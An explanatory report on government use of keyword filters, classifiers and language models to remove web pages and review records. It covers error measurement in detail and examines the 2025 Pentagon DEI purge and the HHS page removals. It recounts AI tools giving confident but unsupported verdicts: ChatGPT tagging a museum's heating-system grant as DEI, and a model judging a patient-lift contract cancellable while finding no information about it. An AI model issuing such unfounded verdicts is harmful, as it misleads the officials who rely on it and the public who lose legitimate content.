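# Government use of AI to remove web pages and review records: error rates and human review

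## How automated review works and how its errors are counted

Automated review is the use of software to decide, or help people decide, what should happen to documents that a government holds or has published. Agencies use it to find web pages that conflict with a new policy, to pick out old secrets they can now safely release, and to black out private details before releasing a file to the public. The software may be a simple word search or a language model like those behind ChatGPT.

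Agencies use such tools because they hold far more text than their staff can read. The US Army, for example, used a language model to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, a person would need about ten minutes for each, or 50,000 hours in all. The Army equates that with 5.7 years, which assumes working around the clock; at 1,800 working hours a year, it is closer to 28 years. But software also repeats a mistake wherever the same pattern appears, so one badly chosen word can cause thousands of pages to be removed in an afternoon. The harm depends on what the agency then does to the document.

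### Four ways to keep something from the public

*Unpublishing* means taking a page off a public website. In late 2018 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment policy for the US government, removed its guidance on transgender employees. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, recorded that the old address then led to a "page not found" (404) error. A new page about workplace discrimination in general appeared around the same time. If the agency has kept the file, it can easily put the page back, but that doesn't help people who needed the page in the weeks it was missing.

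*Redaction* blacks out part of a document before release. Readers can see that something is missing, and the agency keeps the intact original, so it can release a fuller copy later. *Withholding* keeps back the entire record. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions, and a requester who is refused can appeal and then sue. Withholding can also be reversed because the record still exists, though this can take years.

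*Destroying* a record means permanently deleting the last copy. Guidance from the National Archives, which oversees the preservation of US federal records, treats web content as a record that agencies must protect from "unauthorized alteration or destruction". An agency that follows the guidance can unpublish a page without destroying it. An agency that deletes a page without saving a copy does both, and a visitor who sees the 404 error can't tell whether the page was only unpublished or also destroyed.

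Automated review can make two kinds of error. A *false removal* happens when an agency takes down, withholds or blacks out content that the rule it was applying did not cover. A *missed item* is content that the agency should have removed or redacted but left public. Which error is worse depends on the task. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested software that proposes redactions and gave more weight to missed passages, because a secret or a home address can't be made private again once people have copied it. In a purge of web pages, false removals are usually worse, because they deprive readers of content that no rule forbade, while staff can still remove a missed page later.

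### Three kinds of tool

A *keyword filter* is the simplest form of automated review. Someone writes a list of words, and the software flags every document that contains any of them, whatever the context. This is apparently why a Pentagon removal list that Fortune (2025) described included photographs of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Justin Fox, a member of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), drew up a similar "Detection List" for grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal funder of scholarship. It included "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", according to court exhibits that the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) published during its lawsuit over the cancelled grants. A filter using such a list would flag a study of tribal court records from the 1820s as well as a diversity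 workshop.

Keyword filters are known for wrong flags, but they also miss much of what they should catch, because people write about the same thing in different words. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that searchers often mistake a high share of relevant results for a complete search.

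A *classifier* learns from decisions that people have already made. Staff supply a batch of documents with the outcome of each, such as "release" or "withhold", and training adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores reproduce those outcomes. The model then scores each new document, and the agency chooses *thresholds* for acting on the scores. It might withhold everything above 0.9, release everything below 0.1 and send the rest to a person. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) describes an arrangement of this kind for diplomatic cables. Widening the middle range reduces machine errors but gives people more to read. Some systems continue training during the review. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) describes a loop in which a reviewer reads a batch that the classifier has sorted and records a judgement on each document, and these judgements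 become the training examples for the next round.

A classifier typically repeats the errors in the decisions it was trained on. If earlier reviewers withheld too much, it will too. It also does worse on material unlike its training examples, and Larooij and Graus point to earlier research in which performance shifted when the training documents came from a different official or a different reviewer. Having too few examples also causes errors. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) compared several methods of grading search results for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. A classifier with only 16 labelled examples was at least two grades off on 17% of passages, mostly because it graded irrelevant ones too high, compared with no more than 7.7% for a prompted language model. An agency with decades of decisions on file has far more examples to train on. According to a summary in UW-Milwaukee's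 *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification*, the US Defense Department has tried to make this kind of error easier to trace by building a separate model for each exemption rule, so that staff can audit or retrain one without changing the others.

A prompted *language model* needs no past decisions from the agency. Someone writes an instruction in ordinary words, a program adds the document's text, the model generates a reply, and the program or a person takes the decision from the reply. Fox gave ChatGPT 1,162 grant descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and required an answer that began with "Yes" or "No" and gave a brief reason. The prompt did not define DEI, and the words "at all" allowed even the faintest connection to count. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the grants marked "Yes"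 was for a museum's heating and cooling system.

The typical error in this kind of review is a fluent, definite answer to a question that was too vague or about a text that contained too little information. ProPublica obtained code that Sahil Lavingia, another DOGE employee, used to have a language model look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the prompt did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits". For one contract, which paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, the model returned "not found" in every field and still judged it fit to cancel. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said he knew that others would vet the list before any final decision.

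Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, ran a small model five times over each passage in nearly 3,000 British police logs, looking for signs of mental illness, drug misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. When the model found no evidence, that result was nearly always the same on all five runs, but when it did find evidence, its rating of the evidence's strength often changed from run to run.

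### Precision, recall and the base rate

Two fractions describe most of what a tool gets right and wrong. *Precision* is the share of the tool's flags that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the items it should flag that it does flag.

precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + wrong flags)

recall = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + missed items)

Raising recall tends to lower precision, and Larooij and Graus show how much the wording of a prompt alone can change both. They gave a language model 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers. Annotators had marked 1,291 of these as deliberative, meaning roughly that they offer advice or opinion ahead of a decision, which a FOIA exemption allows agencies to withhold. With a one-line question, the model reached a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.46, which means it found about 590 deliberative sentences, missed 700 and wrongly flagged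 240 others. The researchers then explained the legal test in the prompt, had the model work through it step by step, including whether the decision was still open and whether the sentence was opinion or fact, and added five worked examples drawn from sentences the model had previously got wrong. Recall rose to 0.80 and precision fell to 0.54, with about 1,030 sentences found, 260 missed and 870 wrongly flagged. They had chosen a model small enough to run on an agency's own hardware, so larger models might score higher.

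Nearly three in ten of those sentences were deliberative. In a search of a whole website, the *base rate*, the share of all items that belong in the category, may be far lower, which can greatly change the share of flagged items that are errors. In an invented example, an agency has 1,000,000 web pages, and a new rule covers 1% of them. The agency's tool catches 95% of the pages that the rule covers and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

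| Invented example | Rule covers the page | Rule does not cover it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Tool does not flag it | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 59,000 flagged pages, 49,500 (84%) are flagged wrongly, even though the tool's maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. The tool is equally accurate on ordinary and forbidden pages, but the site has 99 times as many ordinary pages, so wrong flags outnumber correct ones. If the rule covered 20% of the site, the same tool would produce 190,000 correct flags and 40,000 wrong ones, so only 17% of its flags would be wrong.

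If staff take ten minutes over each page, as in the Army's calculation, checking every flag in the 1% case takes about 9,800 hours, or five to six years of one person's work. At two minutes a page, it takes nearly 2,000 hours. Reading the entire site at ten minutes a page would take about 167,000 hours, so the tool saves a great deal of labour, but only if the agency still pays staff to check the flags.

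Relins and Birks found the same effect in their police logs. Their model found some evidence of homelessness in 9.7% of incidents. After checking 250 passages by hand and correcting for the errors they found, the researchers estimated 2.9%. The model had treated almost any mention of a person away from home, such as in a hotel or hospital, as a sign of homelessness. Its "no evidence" labels were correct more than 96% of the time for each of the four conditions, as one would hope when most incidents contain no such evidence.

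Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading when the category is rare. Grossman and Cormack give the extreme example of a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant. A review that marks every document as irrelevant is 99% accurate but finds none of the relevant ones.

Agencies often instead report an *agreement rate*, which is how often the tool's decision matches a human reviewer's. It has the same weakness, since a tool that flagged nothing would agree 99% of the time with a perfect reviewer of the invented website. Real reviewers are also far from perfect. Grossman and Cormack cite studies in which two equally competent teams judged the same documents, and of the documents one team marked relevant, the other marked no more than about 70% relevant. So a tool can match a reviewer closely and share the reviewer's errors, or differ from the reviewer and be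 right. Agreement is evidence that the tool is correct only to the extent that there is some other reason to trust the reviewer.

### Estimating errors from a sample

In practice, nobody knows in advance which pages a rule covers, so an agency has to estimate its errors. It usually does this with a *quality-control sample*, in which staff draw items at random and a second reviewer judges them from scratch. The share of errors in the sample is the estimate for the full set of items. The margin of error depends mainly on the size of the sample and very little on the size of the full set.

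Suppose the agency samples 400 of its 59,000 flagged pages. It should find around 336 wrong flags, and can conclude that the true share of wrong flags is within about four percentage points of 84%. This is a useful estimate, and takes about 67 hours of reading. But the result would be much the same whether the tool had missed 500 pages or 50,000, because missed pages were never flagged and so cannot be in the sample.

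Someone therefore has to sample the unflagged pile too. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their human owners, and annotators checked samples of both piles. They rejected 137 of 600 flagged posts and found six disclosures in 361 unflagged ones, or 1.7%. This second figure is the share of unflagged posts that the model should have flagged, which lawyers call *elusion*. The paper labels it a false negative rate, but that term normally means the share of true disclosures that the model missed, and the two can be very different. An elusion of 1.7% among the 941,000 unflagged pages of the invented website would mean about 16,000 missed pages, more than the rule covers in total.

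Rare misses are hard to count. In the invented example, they make up roughly one in 1,900 unflagged pages, so a sample of 1,600 would usually contain one or none. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a sample of that size contains no misses, we can be 95% confident that misses make up no more than 0.23% of the unflagged pages. With 941,000 unflagged pages, there could still be almost 2,200 misses. The agency could rule out very low recall, but it could not tell whether recall was 95% or 81%.

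A more exact answer requires a lot of reading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that the sample needed to estimate recall grows in inverse proportion to the base rate. To estimate recall to within about five percentage points, a simple random sample must include roughly 385 items that truly belong in the category. At a base rate of 1%, that means reading some 38,500 pages, which would take about 6,400 hours at ten minutes each, or two-thirds of the time needed to check every flag.

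Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling the flagged and unflagged items in the sample together and hiding the tool's decision from the reviewer, because it might sway their judgement. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that if a team recalculates its estimate of recall after every batch and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target, actual recall will on average fall short of the target, because the estimate sometimes gets there by chance. In the paper's simplest case, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, the expected recall is about 45%.

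### Where the human reviewer comes in

A person can read each flagged page before it is taken down, so any wrongly flagged pages they catch stay online. This is a lot of work, and deadlines make it harder. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had 30 days to review all its contracts. An agency would need about 56 people reading full time to check the hypothetical website's 59,000 flagged pages in a month. They would still find none of the 500 missed pages unless they also read some of the unflagged ones.

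Someone can hold this position without doing the work. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) ruled on the termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Fox's ChatGPT exercise had played a part in the terminations. The government described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step", but the judge rejected that description and found no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense", as quoted by SDNY Blog, which follows the federal court in Manhattan. People at DOGE had seen the output before the grants ended, but no one had tested the reasons against the grants.

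An agency can spend less by letting the tool act and having staff check a random sample afterwards. This measures the error rate, but by itself it corrects only the errors in the sample. With 49,500 false removals, a check of 400 removed pages would restore about 336 and leave more than 49,000 down. The sample is most useful when the agency has already decided how it will respond to a bad result, such as by setting a stricter threshold and rerunning the tool on everything it removed.

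The easiest way to find errors is to wait for complaints, as the Pentagon did in March 2025 when it restored a handful of posts after their removal came to light, according to MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025). People are more likely to complain about well-known pages, so the number of restored pages reflects how many people were looking at least as much as how many errors there were. Complaints are even less useful for finding wrongful redactions, because readers cannot see what was redacted and so have little basis for objecting. If the review misses something that should have been redacted, such as a private person's address in a released file, the complaint comes after strangers have already read it.

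## The Pentagon's removal of web pages in 2025

In March 2025, the Pentagon restored some of the material it had removed from public view in a search for content about DEI. It had begun removing tens of thousands of photographs, articles and social media posts only weeks earlier. Reporters obtained lists of the flagged items while the removals were under way, so outsiders know a good deal about what the department removed but less about how it chose those items.

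### From the executive order to a list of words

President Trump signed Executive Order 14185, *Restoring America's Fighting Force* (Federal Register, 2025), on 27 January 2025. The order required the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, to abolish DEI offices and barred the armed forces from promoting certain "divisive concepts" about race and sex. Detailed guidance was due within 30 days. The order defines a DEI office but not DEI content, and it does not mention websites or photographs.

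The Department of Defense's *Digital Content Refresh* (2025), a memo dated 26 February, extended the effort to websites on the last of those 30 days. In it, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, gave every "component" (a service, command or agency of the department) until 5 March to remove all news articles, feature articles, photos and videos that "promote" DEI. He also required components to archive whatever they removed.

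The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon DEI removal efforts marred by 'incorrectly' flagged content* quotes the memo's definition of DEI content, which "includes but is not limited to" material that promotes critical race theory, gender ideology, or preferential treatment and quotas by sex, race or ethnicity, "or other DEI-related matters". The definition is open-ended, and its last phrase is circular, so it would give little help to someone sorting photographs of a ship's crew.

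The Defense Media Activity, the Pentagon's publishing arm, hosts about 1,000 military websites as well as DVIDS, a central library of photos, videos and stories. DefenseScoop's *DOD leadership orders components to scrub DEI content across websites, social media* (2025) describes a plan in which this office would help with "systematic" removal and the components would deal with whatever it missed. Parnell exempted some material, including information about base services and biographies of current and past leaders. A unit that could not clean up its social media accounts in time had to hide all the articles, photos and videos it had posted during Joe Biden's presidency until staff could review them.

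Documents that circulated across the department also contained instructions to remove or amend posts on certain subjects and a 59-word list to help staff find them, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military removes words 'history,' 'respect,' 'dignity' from digital presence* (2025). The station published 17 of the terms, which include "gender", "racism" and "social justice", but also "history", "historic", "culture", "respect" and "dignity". A separate instruction covered "firsts", such as the first female Ranger.

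Parnell's memo covered content that promotes DEI, but a word list can only find content that contains certain words. For example, the invented caption "Sailors pay their respects at a historic battlefield" would match the list twice without promoting DEI. Such matches would matter little if staff read the pages before deciding whether to remove them, but officials told the Associated Press (AP), in a story carried by MPR News, that staff were often confused about what to do once they had found a keyword, and erred on the side of removal.

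The memo's vagueness also pushed units towards word searches. *Military was instructed to search keywords including 'first' and 'history'*, by Bertrand, Britzky and Liebermann, cites several defense officials who said that units were simply told to search for words like "ethnicity", "history" and "first", and to interpret the order "broadly". A search for "first" also returns pages that mention first aid or the First Lady. Officials cited by the AP named other search terms, including "bias", "female" and "gay", and it isn't clear that every command used the same list.

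Clearer guidance reached the Navy and Marine Corps on 11 March, one day before their deadline. The Department of the Navy's *DON Implementation of the Department of Defense's Digital Content Refresh Order* (2025) covers articles that focus on "immutable characteristics, such as race, ethnicity, or sex", and content that promotes cultural awareness months. It also gives an example of what should stay online, which is a picture of a Marine of any race or sex firing a weapon, provided that the accompanying words do not draw attention to race or sex. A person could apply this rule to most photographs, but many images were already gone when the guidance arrived.

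### How a page came down

For material on DVIDS, the plan included a human check before removal. The central team scheduled items for removal, and each command had to review its own. But under the Navy's order, the central teams would automatically remove any identified content still up after the deadline, even if the command had done nothing. A command that wanted an exception had to send a detailed justification up its chain of command to Parnell's office.

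Few people were available to do the checking. Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025), in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, reported for the AP that the Marine Corps had one civilian doing the job, who by the service's estimate had identified at least 10,000 images. The memo had been out for eight days. Someone working twelve hours on each of those days would have had about 35 seconds per image, even if they spent no time on images they decided to keep. That is enough time to run a search and skim the results, but hardly enough to judge whether a caption fits a definition.

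Officials told the AP that senior leaders risked being fired or disciplined if someone found that their staff had left up a post celebrating diversity. Nobody seems to have faced a comparable risk for removing too much. In the American Homefront Project's *The Pentagon's DEI purge continues to spark confusion*, an official who helped carry out the purge said that some commanders were going too far and others not far enough. The official wondered whether some of those going too far were engaging in "malicious compliance", trying to make the policy look so bad that someone would reverse it.

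Social media posts took longer to review because the software did not work well on them. Service members and civilians went through years of posts by hand, at night and on weekends. People must therefore have made some of the errors on those accounts, though no one has separated their errors from the software's.

The Pentagon removed a page about Major General Charles Calvin Rogers, the highest-ranking Black service member to receive the Medal of Honor. The page's address included "medal-of-honor-monday", the name of a weekly series. Lead Stories (2025), a fact-checking site, used a browser's developer tools to see what happened when someone opened that address. The Pentagon's server redirected the browser to an almost identical address with "dei" added to the front of the title, making it "deimedal-of-honor-monday". After two more redirects, the browser reached a "page not found" error.

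The article's identification number, which is part of its web address, had not changed. Rogers's photograph was still online, and the Pentagon's own search tool still listed the article. The department seems to have relabelled and hidden the article rather than deleted it, which would explain how it could restore the page so quickly.

Three news accounts agree that software took down Pentagon web pages, but they differ on whether software or people selected them. Officials cited by the AP described a program that searched for keywords and added "DEI" to the address of any matching story or photo, which marked it for removal. In a story from the sports site OutKick, carried by Fox News, a defense official said that employees chose the pages and that the label was added afterwards so that software could later remove everything marked. *Massive purge of Pentagon websites includes content on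 Holocaust remembrance*, by Bertrand, Britzky and Liebermann, cites an internal email and three defense officials and reports that the Pentagon's web administrators ran an automated script that did much of the removal.

The label also revealed, presumably unintentionally, that the Pentagon had filed a Medal of Honor recipient under DEI. Anyone could see this in the address bar, whereas an ordinary error page gives no reason for a page's absence.

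### What the department flagged

The AP's database lists more than 26,000 images from every branch of the military. US officials confirmed that it was genuine, and the AP published it on 7 March. One anonymous official estimated that the purge could eventually remove as many as 100,000 images or posts, once social media and other websites were included. No one has published a final count. CNN obtained a different database, which Bertrand and colleagues say lists more than 24,000 articles that the department had removed or might remove. If the two lists don't overlap much, the department had flagged at least 50,000 items by mid-March.

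Some entries in the AP's list plainly result from matching letters without regard to meaning. The list includes the *Enola Gay* and service members with the surname Gay. It also includes several photos of an Army Corps of Engineers dredging project in California, apparently because they showed a local engineer with that surname. Another photo on the list showed Army biologists recording data about fish, including their weight, size and gender.

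These well-known entries are not typical. Copp and colleagues found that the "vast majority" of entries concerned women and minorities, including milestones such as the first women to pass Marine infantry training. Many others marked commemorative months. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some of the 26,000 images marked for removal* (2025) describes a search for images with a local connection, which found about two dozen. All of them led either to error pages or to pictures of DEI events. This is a small, local sample, and nobody can judge the error pages without finding the missing pictures, but it suggests that few entries showed bombers or fish.

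The removals in CNN's database look worse, because reporters found dozens of articles with no obvious link to DEI, on subjects such as the September 11 attacks, cancer, sexual assault and suicide prevention. At least half a dozen of the removed articles were about the Holocaust, including one about a survivor, Kitty Saks. Another, by an Air Force surgeon general, explained how a healthy lifestyle lowers the risk of breast cancer. Some of the articles marked an awareness month, so a crude search for the commemorations that the policy covered might have caught them, but no one has confirmed this. The reporters were looking for strange cases, so their examples can't be used to estimate an error rate for the other 24,000.

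The department also missed some content. It took down the main page of a story about an all-female aircrew, but at least one photograph remained available. Military Times (2025) found that some articles on the Navajo Code Talkers, who used their language to send coded messages in the Second World War, had disappeared from the Defense Department's website while others remained.

### How many of the removals were wrong

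There is no official error rate, and calculating one would require first deciding what the rule was. Officials told the AP that they had asked the Pentagon whether military "firsts" counted as history that they could restore, and had received no answer. In a video on 20 March, Parnell said that "History is not DEI". The table applies three of the rules circulating that month to five kinds of content. The verdicts are interpretations of the rules and do not come from the department.

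| Content | Navy definition, 11 March | Instruction to remove "firsts" | "History is not DEI", 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the *Enola Gay* | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dredging photo with an engineer surnamed Gay | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| First women to pass Marine infantry training | Covered if the text draws attention to their sex | Covered | Probably not covered |
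| Black History Month event | Covered | Covered only if it celebrates a "first" | Unclear |
| Article on the Navajo Code Talkers | Covered if it focuses on ethnicity | Covered only if it celebrates a "first" | Not covered |

The items in the first two rows are false removals under any of these rules, or would be if the department had taken them down. Only a small part of the AP's list is known to belong in these rows. Whether the items in the other rows are errors depends on the rule. The department probably flagged most of the list correctly by the Navy's definition, but a large part of it was wrong by Parnell's later slogan, since so many of the entries concern women and minorities in military history. Someone who objects to the policy itself would count nearly every entry as an error, but that count would be little evidence of how well the software worked.

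John Ullyot, then the Pentagon press secretary, said that the department had removed content outside the directive in "rare cases", either deliberately or by mistake. Neither Ullyot nor Parnell gave the number of errors or total removals, and no public evidence shows that anyone had checked a random sample.

Reviewing a random sample of 400 entries from the AP's list would have taken about 67 hours, once the reviewers had agreed on a rule. A quick look at every flagged image, at two minutes each, would have taken about 870 hours, or 22 people working full time for a week. Either review would have been a modest amount of work for an organisation the size of the Pentagon.

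### Blaming the AI

The department changed its explanation several times in two weeks. On 7 March, it used its "Rapid Response" social media account to call the reports about the *Enola Gay* "fake news" and deny that it was removing such images. On 22 March, the AP found that at least two of them were still missing.

On 17 March the department acknowledged removing the Rogers page. A spokesperson told NPR's *Pentagon website removes, then restores, page honoring Black Medal of Honor recipient* (2025) that the story was removed "during auto removal process", but did not explain the process or why "dei" had appeared in the address. The Army gave a different reason for removing a page about the 442nd Regimental Combat Team, a mostly Japanese American unit of the Second World War. An Army spokesperson, Christopher Surridge, said that the service had taken down an entire website on Asian American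 and Pacific Islander heritage to comply with the president's order and Hegseth's guidance, according to *Pentagon restores some webpages honoring minority service members but defends DEI purge* (Willingham, Kelleher and Copp, 2025). This sounds like somebody's decision to remove a whole site, which would explain the page's removal without a search error.

Two days later, a defense official attributed the removal of a page about Jackie Robinson, the baseball player and Army veteran, to the search terms used. Boccia and Martinez (2025), in *DOD says it 'mistakenly removed' Jackie Robinson, other content from website*, could not establish which terms had flagged the page. Another official told NPR (*Pentagon restores webpages of Black veterans, Navajo Code Talkers and others*, 2025) that the review had been too hasty in some respects, and that a search for "gay" had flagged the *Enola Gay*.

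On 19 March, Navajo Nation president Buu Nygren wrote on X that White House officials had contacted the Nation's government and blamed an AI program's error for the loss of the Code Talker material, according to KPCW's *Pentagon restores histories of Navajo Code Talkers, states removal was AI mistake* (2025). Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon restores webpages honoring Navajo Code Talkers amid DEI purge* gives a version of this explanation in which the program unintentionally targeted every reference to "Navajo". On 20 March, Parnell blamed "the realities of AI tools and other software" for important content that had been "incorrectly pulled offline to be reviewed".

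OutKick's source, an official, agreed that software had removed the pages but said that employees had flagged them. According to the official, the employees received the task on 27 February and had about a week to examine thousands of documents, with little oversight. The official thought the short deadline led them to make mistakes, including flagging the Robinson page.

Most of these explanations can be true together. People could have written a list of words, a program searched for them, staff added some pages of their own and skimmed some of the results, and a script removed whatever had the label. Different commands may also have used different methods. But the White House's account to the Navajo Nation is hard to accept as it stands. If a program had targeted every mention of "Navajo" across the Pentagon's websites, it should have removed all of the Code Talker articles, but Military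 Times found some still online. Perhaps the program covered only certain sites, or a different word in the missing articles triggered it.

The evidence for keyword searching is strong. It includes the list itself, officials' descriptions of the searches, and mistakes like the fish, which make sense only if the search ignored context. The evidence that a trained classifier or a language model chose any of the pages is much weaker. It consists of the two official statements and the AP's reference to "artificial intelligence computer commands", which the AP describes as searching for keywords, a task that doesn't require AI. Neither Parnell nor the White House named a product, and the department has not published a prompt, a confidence threshold or a log showing why it flagged each page.

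A language model might still have been involved. If asked a vague enough question, it could easily have marked a story about the first women in the Marine infantry as DEI, much as ChatGPT marked a museum's heating system. It is less likely to have flagged a page because of a dredging engineer's surname. The log would show which tool was used for most pages, because a keyword filter would have recorded a matching word and a language model would have returned an answer or a score.

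The Army had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, which it first deployed in spring 2024 and which had 75,000 users by August 2025 (Comanse, 2025, in *Army Intelligence*). The small team that runs CamoGPT hosts open language models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own. The system was still a prototype and had no internet access, so it could not have searched the Pentagon's public websites unless someone had loaded the pages into it. It would be better suited to internal documents such as training materials, which staff could give it with a question about them.

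Used this way, CamoGPT would probably avoid errors like the *Enola Gay* one, but Comanse warns that chatbots can invent facts and that users should always verify the output. The article doesn't discuss the search for DEI material and gives no accuracy figures for CamoGPT on any task. Without such figures, an officer who received a list of suspect lessons from the model could not tell whether one in twenty or one in two had been wrongly flagged, and would have to read them.

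Whatever software the department used, people made the decisions that most affected the number of errors. They put "history" on a list of suspect words, set a one-week deadline and made removal the default. They also took some pages out of public view so that staff could review them before making a final decision, according to Lopez in *Defense Department Reassesses Archived Content*, an article from the Pentagon's own news service. When pages are hidden before review, every wrong flag becomes a false removal, at least temporarily. One defense official told Bertrand and colleagues that the department now saw the need for "a more deliberative process involving human beings".

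### How the errors came to light

Nearly all the known corrections began when someone outside the department noticed that a page was missing. In Rogers's case, social media users spotted the altered web address and The Guardian reported the removal. NPR dates the removal to Friday 14 March, and the page was back on Monday.

The original page said that Rogers had "worked for gender and race equality while in the service". The restored version changed "gender" to "sex", as Huggins also noticed in *Pentagon quietly restores web page on Black Medal of Honor recipient*. "Gender" was on the 59-word list, so it may be why the page was flagged. Later that week the department said it might edit some pages to make them eligible for reposting, and this looks like an early example.

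Axios' *Navajo Code Talkers disappear from military websites after Trump DEI order* (2025) reported on 17 March that at least ten articles mentioning the Code Talkers were missing from the Army's and the Defense Department's sites. Tribes condemned the removals, and the department restored some of the pages on 19 March, according to Tang's *Pentagon restores histories of Navajo Code Talkers, other Native veterans* (2025). The Robinson page returned the same day, after protests from sports commentators and the Jackie Robinson Foundation. It appeared identical to the original and still described Robinson as the first Black vice president of a major US corporation. That week, other officials were still waiting to hear whether such "firsts" were allowed.

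The 442nd's history went back online after local newspapers covered its removal and Ed Case, a member of Congress from Hawaii, wrote to ask for the pages back. Surridge promised the Army would republish articles about the unit "to better align with current guidance", which again allows changes to the text.

Soon after Trump's January order, the Air Force withdrew training courses that included videos about the Tuskegee Airmen, the country's first Black military pilots. It quickly reversed the decision when the White House complained of malicious compliance. Some web pages about the airmen then disappeared in the March purge. The Defense Department restored some of them, but the AP found that others were still missing on 22 March, even though the administration had said the airmen's history was safe.

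The department did not always restore pages promptly after promising to. On 19 March an official told ABC News that it would republish content about the Marines at Iwo Jima. Five days later, a page about Ira Hayes, a Native American Marine who had helped to raise the flag there, was still down. Arizona's two senators, Kelly and Gallego (2025), complained about this in a letter to Hegseth. They also asked the department to restore material about Lori Piestewa, a Hopi soldier and the first American servicewoman to die in combat in Iraq. They wrote that the department was restoring pages "only" when the public held it accountable.

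Other removals seem to have been deliberate. An Air Force page about Colin Powell, headlined "First Black Joint Chiefs chairman also was the youngest", still had "dei" in its web address on 19 March. Boccia and Martinez noted that the Pentagon had not included it among its mistakes. Removing the page was consistent with the instruction about "firsts", although the only apparent difference from Robinson's page is that fewer people had complained.

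Less famous veterans had to find their own missing pages. Jennifer Cannon, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, found on 8 March that a military command had removed a story about her reaching 1,000 combat hours in the F-15E fighter. Cannon wrote that the story had been about "dedication, teamwork, and supporting our ground troops", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *By-Product of DEI Purge*. The engineer in the dredging photos had no tribe, foundation or senator to take up the case, and would have had little reason to check on the photos.

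The department defended the policy throughout. It argued that the military should honour people for their service and patriotism, without presenting them "through the prism" of race or sex, and that DEI divides the force. Parnell said that the department's strength lay in "shared purpose and unity", and that anyone there who called diversity its strength was wrong. On this view, a few mistaken removals were acceptable in a fast clean-up, provided that staff corrected them. This might be persuasive if the mistakes were as rare as Ullyot said and the corrections as reliable as Parnell promised, but the department published nothing that would let anyone check either claim. Ullyot lost his job as press secretary that week, after an outcry over the Robinson page and the statement about it.

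### What may not come back

Officials told the AP that most of the removed images were "gone for good". They may have meant that the images would stay off the public websites, since they added that staff would be careful about restoring anything without senior leaders' approval. If so, the files still exist and a later administration could put them back. Parnell's memo and federal records law required the department to keep what it took down, and the list of 26,000 images was partly meant to show that it was complying. But individual units were responsible for saving the images, and Copp and colleagues report that it may be difficult to make sure that they all did, so some images may be lost.

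On 20 March, four senators who are veterans, Tammy Duckworth, Richard Blumenthal, Mark Kelly and Ruben Gallego, called the corrections "ad hoc, reactive and insufficient" in a letter (U.S. Congress, 2025). They asked Hegseth and Trump to state publicly by 1 April the criteria and timetable for restoring pages, the guidance on archiving, and how many hours of work the purge had taken. No public answer or official count of removals, errors or restorations seems to have appeared. The American Homefront Project reported that the department had restored most of the best-known pages but that the number still missing was unclear. A court ordered the restoration of federal health pages, but none had ordered the department to restore its own, so the department could decide how much to restore.

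Even where a unit kept a record, it may be of limited use. In many cases, workers saved screenshots of the pages before taking them down, and one official told the AP that restoring the pages from screenshots would be difficult.

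## Health pages restored by court order, and how outsiders detect removals

US health agencies took down web pages a month before the Pentagon did, and their staff had even less time to choose which ones. Doctors who relied on the missing pages sued, and two judges ordered the agencies to restore them. Emails and a sworn statement disclosed in the lawsuits describe how one agency picked its pages.

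### Two days to clear the websites

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which required agencies to remove statements and other messages that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology". Agencies had 120 days to report on their progress. But on 29 January, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent a memo telling every agency to take down offending websites and social media accounts by 5 p.m. on 31 January. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sent instructions to its staff on the day of the deadline.

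The fullest account of what staff then did comes from a small HHS agency, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which runs the Patient Safety Network (PSNet), a website where doctors write about medical errors and how to avoid them. According to Sorokin (2025), in *Order on Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, an official named Margie Shofer received a list of PSNet articles on Friday 31 January, found through "word searches" for terms that might conflict with the order. That same day, Shofer narrowed the list to articles that seemed to concern the order's subject, and Shofer's team told a contractor to remove them. About 20 items came down, and the site's editors found out afterwards.

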